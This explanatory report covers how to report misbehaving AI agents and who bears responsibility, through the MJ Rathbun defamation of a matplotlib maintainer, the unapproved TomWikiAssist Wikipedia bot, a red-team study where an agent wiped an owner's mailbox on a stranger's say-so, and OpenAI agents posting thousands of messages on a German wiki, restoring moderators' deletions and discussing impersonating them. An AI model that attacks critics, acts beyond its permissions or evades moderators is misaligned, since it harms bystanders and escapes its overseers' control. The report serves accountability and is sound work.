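None of this stops the account from bothering other projects, so a user also has to report the account or the post to GitHub's staff, who can suspend the account across the site. It helps to include links to several projects, because an account that looks clumsy in one may have sent the same useless change to many others. GitHub has no equivalent of Wikipedia's stop button, so a user can only message the operator through the bot's account or any contact details on its profile.

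Reddit has a similar division. The report button under a post alerts the volunteer moderators of the subreddit (themed forum) where it appeared. They can remove the post and ban the account from that subreddit. Reports about breaches of Reddit's site-wide rules also go to the company's staff, who can suspend the account everywhere and withdraw the developer's access to Reddit's programming interface. On Reddit, "admin" means an employee, so a request to "the admins" goes to different people than it would on Wikipedia.

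### Reporting an agent to its model provider

Blocking an agent on one site doesn't stop it from using others. In Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026), researchers reported that OpenAI agents that had turned a German-language wiki into a message board had also used at least ten other sites. The model's provider can stop an agent on every site at once, unless the operator switches to another model.

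OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both accept reports from people who aren't their customers. OpenAI's *Report Content* form covers possible breaches of its usage policies and illegal content. OpenAI asks for web addresses and a detailed explanation of anything the reporter thinks is illegal. It promises to keep the report confidential and says the reporter should receive confirmation that it arrived. If OpenAI takes action, it will notify the content's owner. It doesn't promise to tell the reporter what it decided.

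Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* invites the public to report content that breaks its policies or local laws. People can use a form to report an answer they received from Claude or a conversation that another user has shared. Anthropic also gives an email address for reporting harmful outputs. After a warning, the company may stop processing reports from people who often send obviously unfounded ones.

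Neither route works for the seller whom an agent falsely accused on the radio forum, because she never used the model and the accusation isn't in a shared conversation. She may not know which company's model wrote it. OpenAI lets people report a conversation from inside ChatGPT, but that doesn't help someone who came across the agent elsewhere. Her best option is to use the general form or email address and include the exact text, the time and time zone, the link, and the name of the agent's account.

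Researchers who find a repeatable flaw, such as text that reliably lets an attacker hijack someone else's agent, can also report it to OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a reward programme. The programme covers faults in the product, so a single nasty post probably wouldn't qualify.

Providers do close a lot of accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. These totals cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic doesn't say how many bans began with an outsider's complaint, so the seller can't use them to estimate how likely her report is to succeed.

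Sometimes the provider issues the warning. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives users in the European Union a complaint route that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The Act has applied in full since February 2024 and covers online services offered in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere. It distinguishes illegal content from content that only breaks a platform's own rules.

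If the radio forum sells advertising and serves collectors in the EU, the seller can use the act. Every service that hosts users' content, whatever its size, must provide an electronic way to report illegal content. She needs to give the exact link, explain why the post is illegal (defamation, for instance), add her name and email address, and confirm that she is acting in good faith. The forum must acknowledge the notice, decide on it carefully and without bias, and tell her the result and how she can contest it. A precise enough notice can also put the forum's immunity from liability for the post at risk. The act requires a "timely" decision but sets no deadline, and a bot can post a great deal before the forum decides.

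If the forum removes the accusation or suspends the agent's account, it must send the account holder a statement of reasons. The statement must explain what the forum did, which facts and which law or house rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools to decide, and how to challenge the decision. Two exceptions matter for bots. The forum doesn't need to send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive commercial material in large volumes. The act's preamble mentions bots and fake accounts as typical ways of spreading such material.

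Larger platforms must also offer a free internal appeal for at least six months after a decision. The person who sent the notice can use it if the platform refuses to act, and so can the user whose post or account the platform restricted. Software can't decide these appeals without staff supervision. Either person can also go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. The user usually pays little or nothing, but the decision doesn't bind the platform.

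Small platforms don't have to offer the internal appeal or deal with the outside dispute body. The exemption covers businesses with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless they have enough users for the European Commission to designate them as very large. A hobby forum would almost certainly qualify. If it ignored the seller's notice, she could complain to the national regulator that it had broken the act. It isn't the regulator's job to rule on whether the accusation was false, so she would need a court for that.

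A bot may also be a nuisance without doing anything illegal. Suppose an undeclared agent posts thirty dull but lawful answers a day, against the forum's rules. The act requires the forum to apply its own rules diligently and fairly, but the reporting procedure covers only illegal content. Someone who reports a breach of those rules therefore has no clear right to an acknowledgement, a decision or an appeal. If the forum suspends the agent, though, its operator is entitled to reasons, and on a larger platform to an appeal as well.

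The Commission has designated Wikipedia as a very large platform, so the small-business exemption doesn't apply. But the act defines content moderation as something a service's provider does, and on Wikipedia volunteers place most of the blocks. An operator who wanted to take an administrator's block to an outside dispute body would first have to argue that the block counted as a decision by the Wikimedia Foundation.

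### Who can appeal for a bot

The operator appeals a bot's block, and on Wikipedia she should do so from her own account. An administrator who had no part in the block reviews the request and can lift the block on conditions, such as keeping the bot away from certain pages. An operator who is also an administrator can't unblock her own bot.

A person whom administrators mistake for a bot can also appeal. Blocked users can normally request a review on their own talk page. If they lose access to that page, they can use a separate online request system. Someone under a global lock has to email the stewards. When administrators only suspect that an account is an unapproved bot, they should leave the autoblock off so that a mistaken block doesn't spread to everyone else in the same house or office.

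If Wikipedia blocks an operator for personal misconduct, administrators may block her bots for the same period, even if the bots work perfectly. In April 2024 an editor on the bots noticeboard suggested giving such "innocent bots" to new owners. Others replied that a bot is an extension of its operator, so nobody should hand over its account. If the code was available, another volunteer could run a copy from a new account.

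Under the Digital Services Act, too, an agent's operator has to bring the appeal or authorise a qualifying non-profit organisation to do it. The Act gives its rights to a "recipient of the service", which must be a natural person or a legal entity such as a company, and an agent is neither. An anonymous operator may have to reveal their identity to get the account back.

In several emails to Libera.Chat staff, people running AI agents argued that the network's bot policy didn't cover their software. Under that policy, a bot may not join a channel without permission from the people who run the channel, and staff assume that a language model may take any action its software allows. The staff decided against naming particular programs in the policy because they expected operators and agents whose software wasn't listed to conclude that they were exempt.

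An agent can also try to argue its own case. The Wikipedian reports that TomWikiAssist couldn't file a complaint at the administrators' noticeboard because it was blocked, so it asked uninvolved editors to file one for it. After it also lost access to its talk page, it kept complaining on a blog and on Moltbook, where Wikipedia's administrators had no authority.

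## Is the operator responsible for what the bot decided by itself?

The operator of an AI agent can sometimes truthfully say that nobody told it to do what people are complaining about. This excuse isn't available for a script, because a programmer wrote the rule behind each edit. Two incidents from early 2026 help show how much this excuses the operator. In both, an agent quarrelled in public with volunteers who had rejected its work, and the operator later explained what they had and hadn't told it to do.

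### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun sent the project a pull request with a small speed improvement. Shambaugh closed it because matplotlib requires the involvement of a human who can show that they understand any new code. He had also set this task aside for beginners. He had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than he would have spent making the change.

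Willison (2026) noted that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the attack to 11 February. The post was about 1,100 words long and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider internet for personal information. The post accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt insecure and threatened, and presented invented details as fact.

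Many readers believed the agent's attack. In a second post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with fake quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had generated. A reporter apologised and the site retracted the article. The agent also published an apology, but its attack stayed online, and no human had yet taken responsibility for it.

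The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. According to the account quoted on The Shamblog, MJ Rathbun was "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, which meant no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

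The agent's job was to find bugs in open-source science projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator told it to schedule its own reminders to look for new projects and respond to comments. It also had to blog often about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. The blog was therefore the operator's main way of supervising the agent, and its posts became public before the operator had approved them.

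The operator described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". They would ask what code the agent had fixed, or tell it to respond however it wanted. When it reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. After the agent reported negative reactions, they told it "you should act more professional".

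The apology was conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." By then, Shambaugh had published three long posts about the harm.

The operator also released SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not let humans or AI bully it. Its "only real rule" forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, and allows everything else. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, which is elaborate wording that gets around its safety training, but Shambaugh found nothing like that in the file. A blogger he quotes, Theahura, called it "a very tame configuration".

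The agent, MJ Rathbun, kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. The agent then stopped posting on GitHub.

### How likely is it that the agent acted alone?

Shambaugh considered three explanations and put odds on each.

| What may have happened | His odds | Some of his evidence |
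|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or review | 75% | Activity day and night, long posts in quick succession, an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose story nobody can check, and who could message the agent throughout |
| A human wrote it while posing as an AI | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, and many humans posing as agents on Moltbook |

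The best physical evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh analyzed it using a method a reader had sent him and reported on The Shamblog that the agent had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, publishing the attack eight hours in. A person would struggle to keep this up, so the record counts heavily against the third explanation.

The activity on GitHub does little to show whether the agent decided to attack by itself or the operator told it to. It would look the same if the operator had privately sent the agent a six-word message telling it to hit back. Shambaugh also compared writing styles and found that the operator's post wandered and had spelling mistakes, while the agent's posts had the headings and rhythms of AI text. That is good evidence that a model wrote the attack, but a model could also have written it on the operator's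 orders. The case against an order depends partly on the word of the operator, who has an obvious reason to play down their role. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, put the probability that the agent acted on its own at 75%, which is a careful estimate but still a judgement.

Shambaugh splits the 75% into two possibilities, without giving odds for each. The operator may have written a combative personality file, or the agent may have edited the file until it became combative, which OpenClaw allows. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh suspects that both the operator and the agent shaped the file.

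If the operator ordered or wrote the attack, the operator is clearly responsible. If the operator wrote a file telling the agent to push back, and then told it to handle comments on its own, there is little doubt that the operator is responsible. The operator has a serious excuse only if the agent largely rewrote its own personality.

The bot's degree of autonomy matters in judging this operator, because ordering an attack on a stranger is much worse than failing to prevent one. Shambaugh himself thinks the precise degree changes little, because personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace either way. He is right as far as future victims are concerned, since they need protection from both malicious and careless operators.

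### TomWikiAssist and its operator

TomWikiAssist, the agent that edited Wikipedia without the required approval, did less damage. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, has spoken to the press under his own name. He is chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI software for financial modelling. Jacobs told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026).

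ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), which summarises the same interview, reports that Jacobs asked the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. After it had edited several, he let it work alone and stopped following it closely. He had worried that it would make mistakes, and he found some of its articles strange.

The agent wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting. On 6 March, volunteers flagged its article on Long Bets, which The Wikipedian considered a competent summary that wouldn't have survived expert scrutiny. The agent admitted that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page saying "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing", though nobody could have held it to that. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who later proposed Wikipedia's guideline against AI-written articles, blocked the account.

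Several days later Lebleu asked what the account was for, and whether Jacobs had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to itself. The agent's answer, reported in the blog post *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), was that Jacobs had set a general direction, the agent had picked the articles, and he hadn't reviewed the edits before they went live. An agent's description of how it works is weak evidence, but Jacobs's interview supports this one, and he had little to gain by admitting that he had stopped checking.

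According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), the agent admitted that it had skipped the approval process because approval was slow. But Wikipedia's rules made Jacobs responsible for applying.

The agent then complained that one editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It described requests for its operator's identity as attacks on a private individual, and called it harassment when an editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, the model it ran on. When it moved its complaints to its blog, 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* presented the posts as the angry blogs of a banned AI.

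But Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. Gizmodo concluded that the agent had been acting out a personality at its owner's request. His admission is too vague to prove that, because it leaves unclear when he made the suggestion and whether he asked for an aggrieved tone. But it does make the posts poor evidence that the agent decided to protest by itself. Readers of the blog couldn't have known this until a journalist asked him.

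Reports conflict about whether the string worked. The Wikipedian reports that it silenced the agent the first time but not the second. The editor whom the agent had accused found evidence in its public code that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. Gizmodo reports only that the string didn't work. If The Wikipedian is right, Jacobs made his agent harder for others to interrupt after Wikipedia had blocked it, which would weaken the claim that the agent acted on its own.

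Jacobs thought the editors had overreacted. He told Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, that they seemed "quite disoriented and terrified", according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. Some may have been, but they had also found an unapproved bot writing encyclopedia articles, and it was sensible to ask who ran it.

### Finding the operator without exposing anyone

The agent had given Jacobs's full name without being asked. This put Wikipedia's editors in an awkward position, because the site lets users reveal their own names but strictly forbids "outing", or revealing another user's real identity. The ban protects people who edit under pseudonyms from harassment at home or at work.

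Whether the agent broke the rule therefore depends on whether its statements count as its operator's. If they do, Jacobs in effect named himself. If the agent acted independently, it exposed a private person, and any editor who repeated the name risked making the exposure worse. An operator who blames the agent for its edits but treats its disclosure as his own statement would have to explain why the two are different. The name could also have been wrong, since a language model can produce a plausible false name as easily as a true one.

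One editor tried to check by asking for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts. When the agent refused, he emailed the account to ask "Is this Bryan?" The agent didn't reply. The editor had a good reason to look for a human, but he didn't need those accounts, because Wikipedia's bot policy only requires the operator's Wikipedia account. Jacobs could have logged in under any pseudonym, confirmed that the agent was his and answered the questions himself.

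Shambaugh found a similar way around the problem when he was looking for MJ Rathbun's operator. He invited the operator to write to him anonymously with a unique key, then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the writer controlled the agent without revealing who they were. An anonymous operator can still explain what happened, stop the agent and take down a post, but someone who wants compensation needs to know the operator's name.

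### A stranger's secret

In both cases the agent was pursuing a task its operator had given it. An agent can also do damage because somebody else asked it to. Shapira and colleagues tested this repeatedly during two weeks of trying to make OpenClaw agents fail. They ran six agents on two Discord chat servers. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use any tool on it. The researchers were testing whether particular failures could happen at all, so their cases don't show how often such failures occur.

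One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, posed as a stranger. She asked Ash by email to keep a secret, gave it an invented password, and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she pressed it, it looked for alternatives and offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm.

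Ash then wiped its local email setup and announced that the reset was complete. The email was still on the mail provider's website, where Chris could read it. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand, and responded, "You broke my toy".

Ash asked for confirmation before doing something drastic, but it asked the stranger instead of Chris, who owned the mailbox and would have had to repair it. Chris heard nothing until the mailbox was gone. A confirmation step protects an operator only if the agent asks the person whose consent it needs. In another test, Ash gave a list of 124 emails to someone who wasn't its owner because he claimed to be in a hurry.

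Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. A level 2 agent can carry out a defined task but, unlike a level 3 agent, can't recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a human. An operator who leaves a level 2 agent unattended is relying on the agent for a judgement it can't make.

The researchers ask who is responsible when an agent has to choose between its owner's interests and a stranger's secret, and write that they "do not have answers to this". In a privacy case, they also leave open whether to blame the person who requested the emails or whoever created the agent without enough safeguards. They rule out the agent itself, using "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and call on lawyers and policymakers to work out how to divide it.

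The division of blame seems clearer in Ash's case. If this hadn't been an experiment, the stranger would deserve most of the blame, because she approved a step that the agent had called "nuclear" on a mailbox that wasn't hers. Blame is harder to divide when nobody intended any harm.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known case for excusing operators in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He began with the ordinary idea that people are responsible for their actions only if they have enough knowledge and control. An operator who follows a conventional machine's manual can have both. If the machine does something the manual didn't mention, the manufacturer is to blame.

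A learning machine's behaviour keeps changing with experience after it leaves the factory. Matthias argued that neither its maker nor its operator can then fully predict or control it, so it would be unjust to blame either of them for what it does. The machine can't take the blame either. This leaves a "responsibility gap", meaning that no human is fairly responsible for some harms.

MJ Rathbun fits this description quite well if the agent rewrote its own personality. It could edit its personality file, it had absorbed material from Moltbook, and its operator didn't know how some of the lines had got into the file. Models from several companies had produced its text at different times. Nobody could have predicted on Monday that it would publish an attack on Scott Shambaugh that Wednesday.

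But people are often responsible for harms they couldn't specifically predict. The owner of an aggressive dog doesn't know whom it will bite, but is responsible if they could expect it to bite someone. That depends on what they know about the dog and where they let it run.

Matthias's idea of control is also too demanding for an agent that acts through accounts and tools. An operator can stop a sentence from reaching a website without understanding why the model produced it, either by making the agent save drafts or by giving it an account that can read but not post. The model remains as unpredictable as before, but it can't publish what it writes.

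Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) rejects the gap, arguing that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with such machines. That seems right for at least part of the problem. Matthias's argument concerns blame, but even an operator who deserves no blame can switch the agent off, read its logs and correct a false post, and often nobody else can. A gap in blame wouldn't excuse the operator from those duties. Some statutes also bar the defence that the AI acted alone.

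### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite mistake, in which people blame the human closest to an automated system when it fails, even if that human had little control over it. She called this a moral crumple zone because the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on human error although the design of the systems had contributed.

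Her warning applies to some of what happened to Shambaugh. MJ Rathbun's operator didn't train the models or design OpenClaw, whose standard personality file tells agents to have opinions and invites them to rewrite the file. Shambaugh points out that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked on their websites, but this agent wrote and published one. If everybody blames the operator, the software's maker has less reason to change its defaults, and the model providers have less reason to find out which model wrote the post.

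The operators in these two cases, though, had much more control than Elish's pilots and plant workers. They chose the software, set the task, picked the permissions and could turn it off, and no employer had assigned them to a system they couldn't change. Her idea fits better when a company tells an employee to approve 300 agent posts a day and then blames that employee for missing a bad one.

Several people can be responsible at once. A default that encourages agents to rewrite their own instructions may be bad, and an operator who never checks the result may still be careless.

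### The decision to leave it alone

The most direct reply to the responsibility gap is that the operator's blameworthy act came earlier, when they chose to run an agent with nobody watching it. Philosophers call this "tracing". A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people trace the blame back to the decision to drink before driving. Aristotle made a similar point about laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk.

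Two readers of The Shamblog also held the operator responsible. One, signing as Mark, parodied the operator's defence as having pulled the trigger without looking, so that it wasn't really their fault if they hit something. Another thought it was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The second comparison is better because the operator left a dangerous capability unattended but, as far as the evidence shows, didn't aim at anyone.

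Tracing blame for a harm back to an earlier choice works only if the person could have foreseen that sort of harm when they chose, a weakness the philosopher Manuel Vargas examined in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). Drunk drivers can foresee a crash because the danger is widely known. In early February 2026, OpenClaw had been popular for about two weeks, and far fewer people knew what its agents did when someone rejected their code.

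Luck also complicates the reply. Moltbook attracted 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. Some of their operators surely wrote equally cocky personality files and checked them just as rarely, but their agents never attacked anyone. If running the agent was the blameworthy act, those operators did the same thing. It may be fair to criticise them all equally for carelessness but ask only the operator whose agent did damage to repair it. The others also never had to decide what to do after their agent had attacked a stranger.

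A fair judgement of the operator's responsibility depends partly on their decision to run the agent unsupervised, but also on what they could foresee and control, and whether they could stop the agent once it had gone wrong.

### What could the operators foresee?

Open-source projects reject pull requests every day, so MJ Rathbun's operator could expect refusals. They had told the agent to blog often and to answer comments without asking them first, and its personality file included an instruction not to back down, so public rows were likely. A researched attack on one volunteer's character was harder to foresee, and Shambaugh, its target, called it the first of its kind. The file's rule against being an asshole suggests that whoever wrote it, whether the operator or the agent, had at least considered that the agent might behave badly.

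If the agent had rewritten the file, the operator could have known that it might add lines, though not which ones, because OpenClaw's standard file includes an instruction for the agent to keep updating it. The operator could have compared the file with the original once a week.

Jacobs had more warning. MJ Rathbun had been in the news for several weeks when TomWikiAssist got into trouble, and his own agent blogged about similar themes. *Tom's Notes* (tom-assistant, 2026) lists a post titled "What Would I Do If Someone Rejected My PR For Being AI?" Jacobs may not have read it, but he didn't need it to foresee the main risk on Wikipedia, which was that the agent would add bad material and waste volunteers' time. He had worried about mistakes himself. A published rule also made the block predictable.

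### What could they control?

MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent on an isolated machine with separate accounts, which kept the operator's own data safe if the agent misbehaved. They took no comparable step to protect the people it dealt with, although they easily could have. The agent was already reporting comments to them, and instead of telling it to stop asking, they could have told it to show them its replies before posting. They could also have kept the blog private, which would have worked just as well for checking on the agent's work.

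Switching between model providers made matters worse because a provider that sees only part of an agent's activity is less likely to notice a problem and step in. An operator who deliberately limits what others can see should expect to do more of the monitoring.

Jacobs could have kept reviewing the agent's edits, as he did at first, but he stopped even though some of its articles seemed strange to him. He could also have asked it to propose changes on discussion pages, or applied for approval and let Wikipedia's volunteers check a trial. To prevent angry posts, the agent's blog had a rule that each post must wait 24 to 48 hours before publication. Such a delay does little unless a person uses it to read the draft, and "The Interrogation" came out anyway.

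### What could they stop?

In a comment on GitHub, MJ Rathbun disputed that its operator was responsible. It argued that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, but an operator can do little to an agent except add a line to its instructions. It also claimed that guidance given after the attack proved little, because the attack had already happened.

The first point is wrong, because the operator could have shut down the virtual machine, closed the agent's accounts or removed its permission to publish. An operator has far more power over an agent than an employer has over an employee, who can continue to blog after work. The second point offers some defence against blame, but only for the first few hours.

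When the operator told the agent to act more professionally, they already knew that people were objecting to its conduct. They could have deleted the attack, posted a correction or contacted Shambaugh that day, but they left the agent running and the post up. The operator is most clearly to blame for leaving the post up, because they could have removed it whether the agent acted alone, followed an order or never existed.

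Lebleu's block stopped TomWikiAssist's editing, so Jacobs's own power to stop the agent mattered less until it returned to argue on its talk page and then on other sites. Jacobs could have ended this with a short message to the editors from his own account. He has said he may have encouraged the agent to write about the dispute instead. The harm was modest, mainly hours of volunteers' time, and he should not be treated like someone who had left a false accusation online for six days. But he chose the task, had doubts about the results and stopped checking them, so he is responsible for the edits in the ordinary sense, even though the agent picked the articles.

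A more careful operator could have a much better excuse. Suppose the engineer with the radio forum had set his agent to save every reply as a draft, tested the setting and kept the software up to date, but a hidden flaw in an update let the agent publish an accusation overnight. Most of the blame would lie with the software's maker, because he couldn't reasonably have foreseen the flaw and had taken sensible steps to prevent such a post. He would still have to switch the agent off once he read the seller's message.

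## What happens when the agents belong to an AI developer or tester?

An AI developer that runs its own agents has few others to blame when those agents misbehave. It trained the model, set the task and holds the records of every run, and it often wrote the software around the model too.

When the agents belong to an AI developer or tester, one company can explain what happened, stop the agents and repair the damage, which should make accountability simpler. But when OpenAI's agents wrote to other people's websites in 2026, the site owners didn't know whose agents they were, and OpenAI was slow to tell them.

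### A message board on DseWiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that is about 25 years old and that anyone can edit. Almost nobody uses it any more. *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* (ICT Business) reports about 20 edits in the previous decade. In May 2026, AI agents began leaving messages there for one another. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the dates up to July in this table.

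| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up |
| 16 June | Agents begin a week of heavy posting, with about 13,000 edits |
| 19 June | Agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages and make backup copies |
| 22 June | The posting stops |
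| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the messages |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms that the agents were its own |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes rules for disclosing such incidents |

The agents seem to have been answering research questions against a time limit and leaving answers for others working on the same tasks. According to Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, the researchers who found the messages think OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to post on it. Some old sites let them post anyway. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the exercise as a likely test of hacking ability, but that seems doubtful because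 many of the questions were about topics such as cancer rates in Iowa.

Together, the agents made 13,000 edits in one week in June, or a little over one a minute. That isn't fast for a bot, but DseWiki normally got about two edits a year, and the agents restored what its moderators deleted. Some of the messages discussed impersonating the moderators.

Press reports give different totals for this activity. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. ICT Business gives nearly 17,000 edits and about 18,000 posts, and Ars Technica gives 18,000 messages. The two figures for edits are compatible, since "more than 15,000" is a minimum. There may be more posts than edits because an agent can add several messages in one edit.

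The agents also used about 3,700 different names, or one for every five messages. The number of agents can't be worked out from the number of names, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

About half of the agents chose names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This alone is weak evidence, because anyone can type such a name on an open wiki. About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The researchers also found that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the wiki after the episode. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own when it referred to the "wiki incident" in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed the full statement.

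### When did OpenAI know?

The wiki's moderator had noticed unwanted posts by 2 June, but it took much longer to identify them as the work of one company's agents. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found the posts in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agents. With two colleagues, they published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September, making the incident public three months after the moderator's first clean-up.

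OpenAI hasn't said when it found out about its agents' activity on the wiki. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with a separate July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The researchers' evidence suggests an earlier date. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the wiki. The researchers inferred that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down.

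Both accounts could be true. An engineer may have stopped a misbehaving run in June without senior officials hearing about it until August. The burst of edits on 1 and 2 July is harder to explain, because if OpenAI deliberately shut the agents down on 22 June, it either missed some or started others that could do the same thing. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the date an employee first saw the messages.

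OpenAI disputes parts of the story. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. A spokesperson said it was false that the legal team had discouraged investigation, but that denial doesn't cover the other colleagues. When a security researcher described the agents' attempts to tamper with the site as attempted hacking, OpenAI rejected that description. It also said the wiki activity didn't belong in a report on the Hugging Face break-in because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

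The last point is fair, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI never published a separate report on the wiki. According to its statement, the company treated the incident as another case of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and had already described similar cases in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, contacting Hugging Face immediately and telling the public the next day.

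OpenAI's two categories make sense for its own staff, because a break-in requires different work from a strange test result. They matter much less to a website owner, who has to remove thousands of posts either way. Reuters described the wider activity as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. People would normally expect a company that had accidentally spammed a small website to tell the owner.

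### More sites turn up

After the researchers published their report, other people began looking for the same agents elsewhere. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases.

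By 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman had reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. The investigators' counts differed, but all those the reporters spoke to had found more than ten additional sites. Von Arx's group counted 23. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to one of the additional sites, a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008.

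These counts are less certain than the evidence from DseWiki. Axios noted that most finds were a handful of posts, that many lacked independent confirmation, and that volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. Still, OpenAI mentioned "several" sites in its statement, so DseWiki wasn't the only one.

### What Wikimedia found

The Wikimedia Foundation read the reports and searched its own systems. On 5 October, its chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, reported that the foundation had found activity by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length.

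The agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis without seeking approval. Almost all of their edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where people can practise without changing an article. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool. Wikimedia called those "potentially malicious" because it believed the agents wanted to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to misuse Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. Other agents that were "likely" OpenAI's used Etherpad to keep notes about their tasks.

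The agents also put a heavy load on Wikimedia's servers. They made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches Wikimedia's database of facts. That traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May, during which half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

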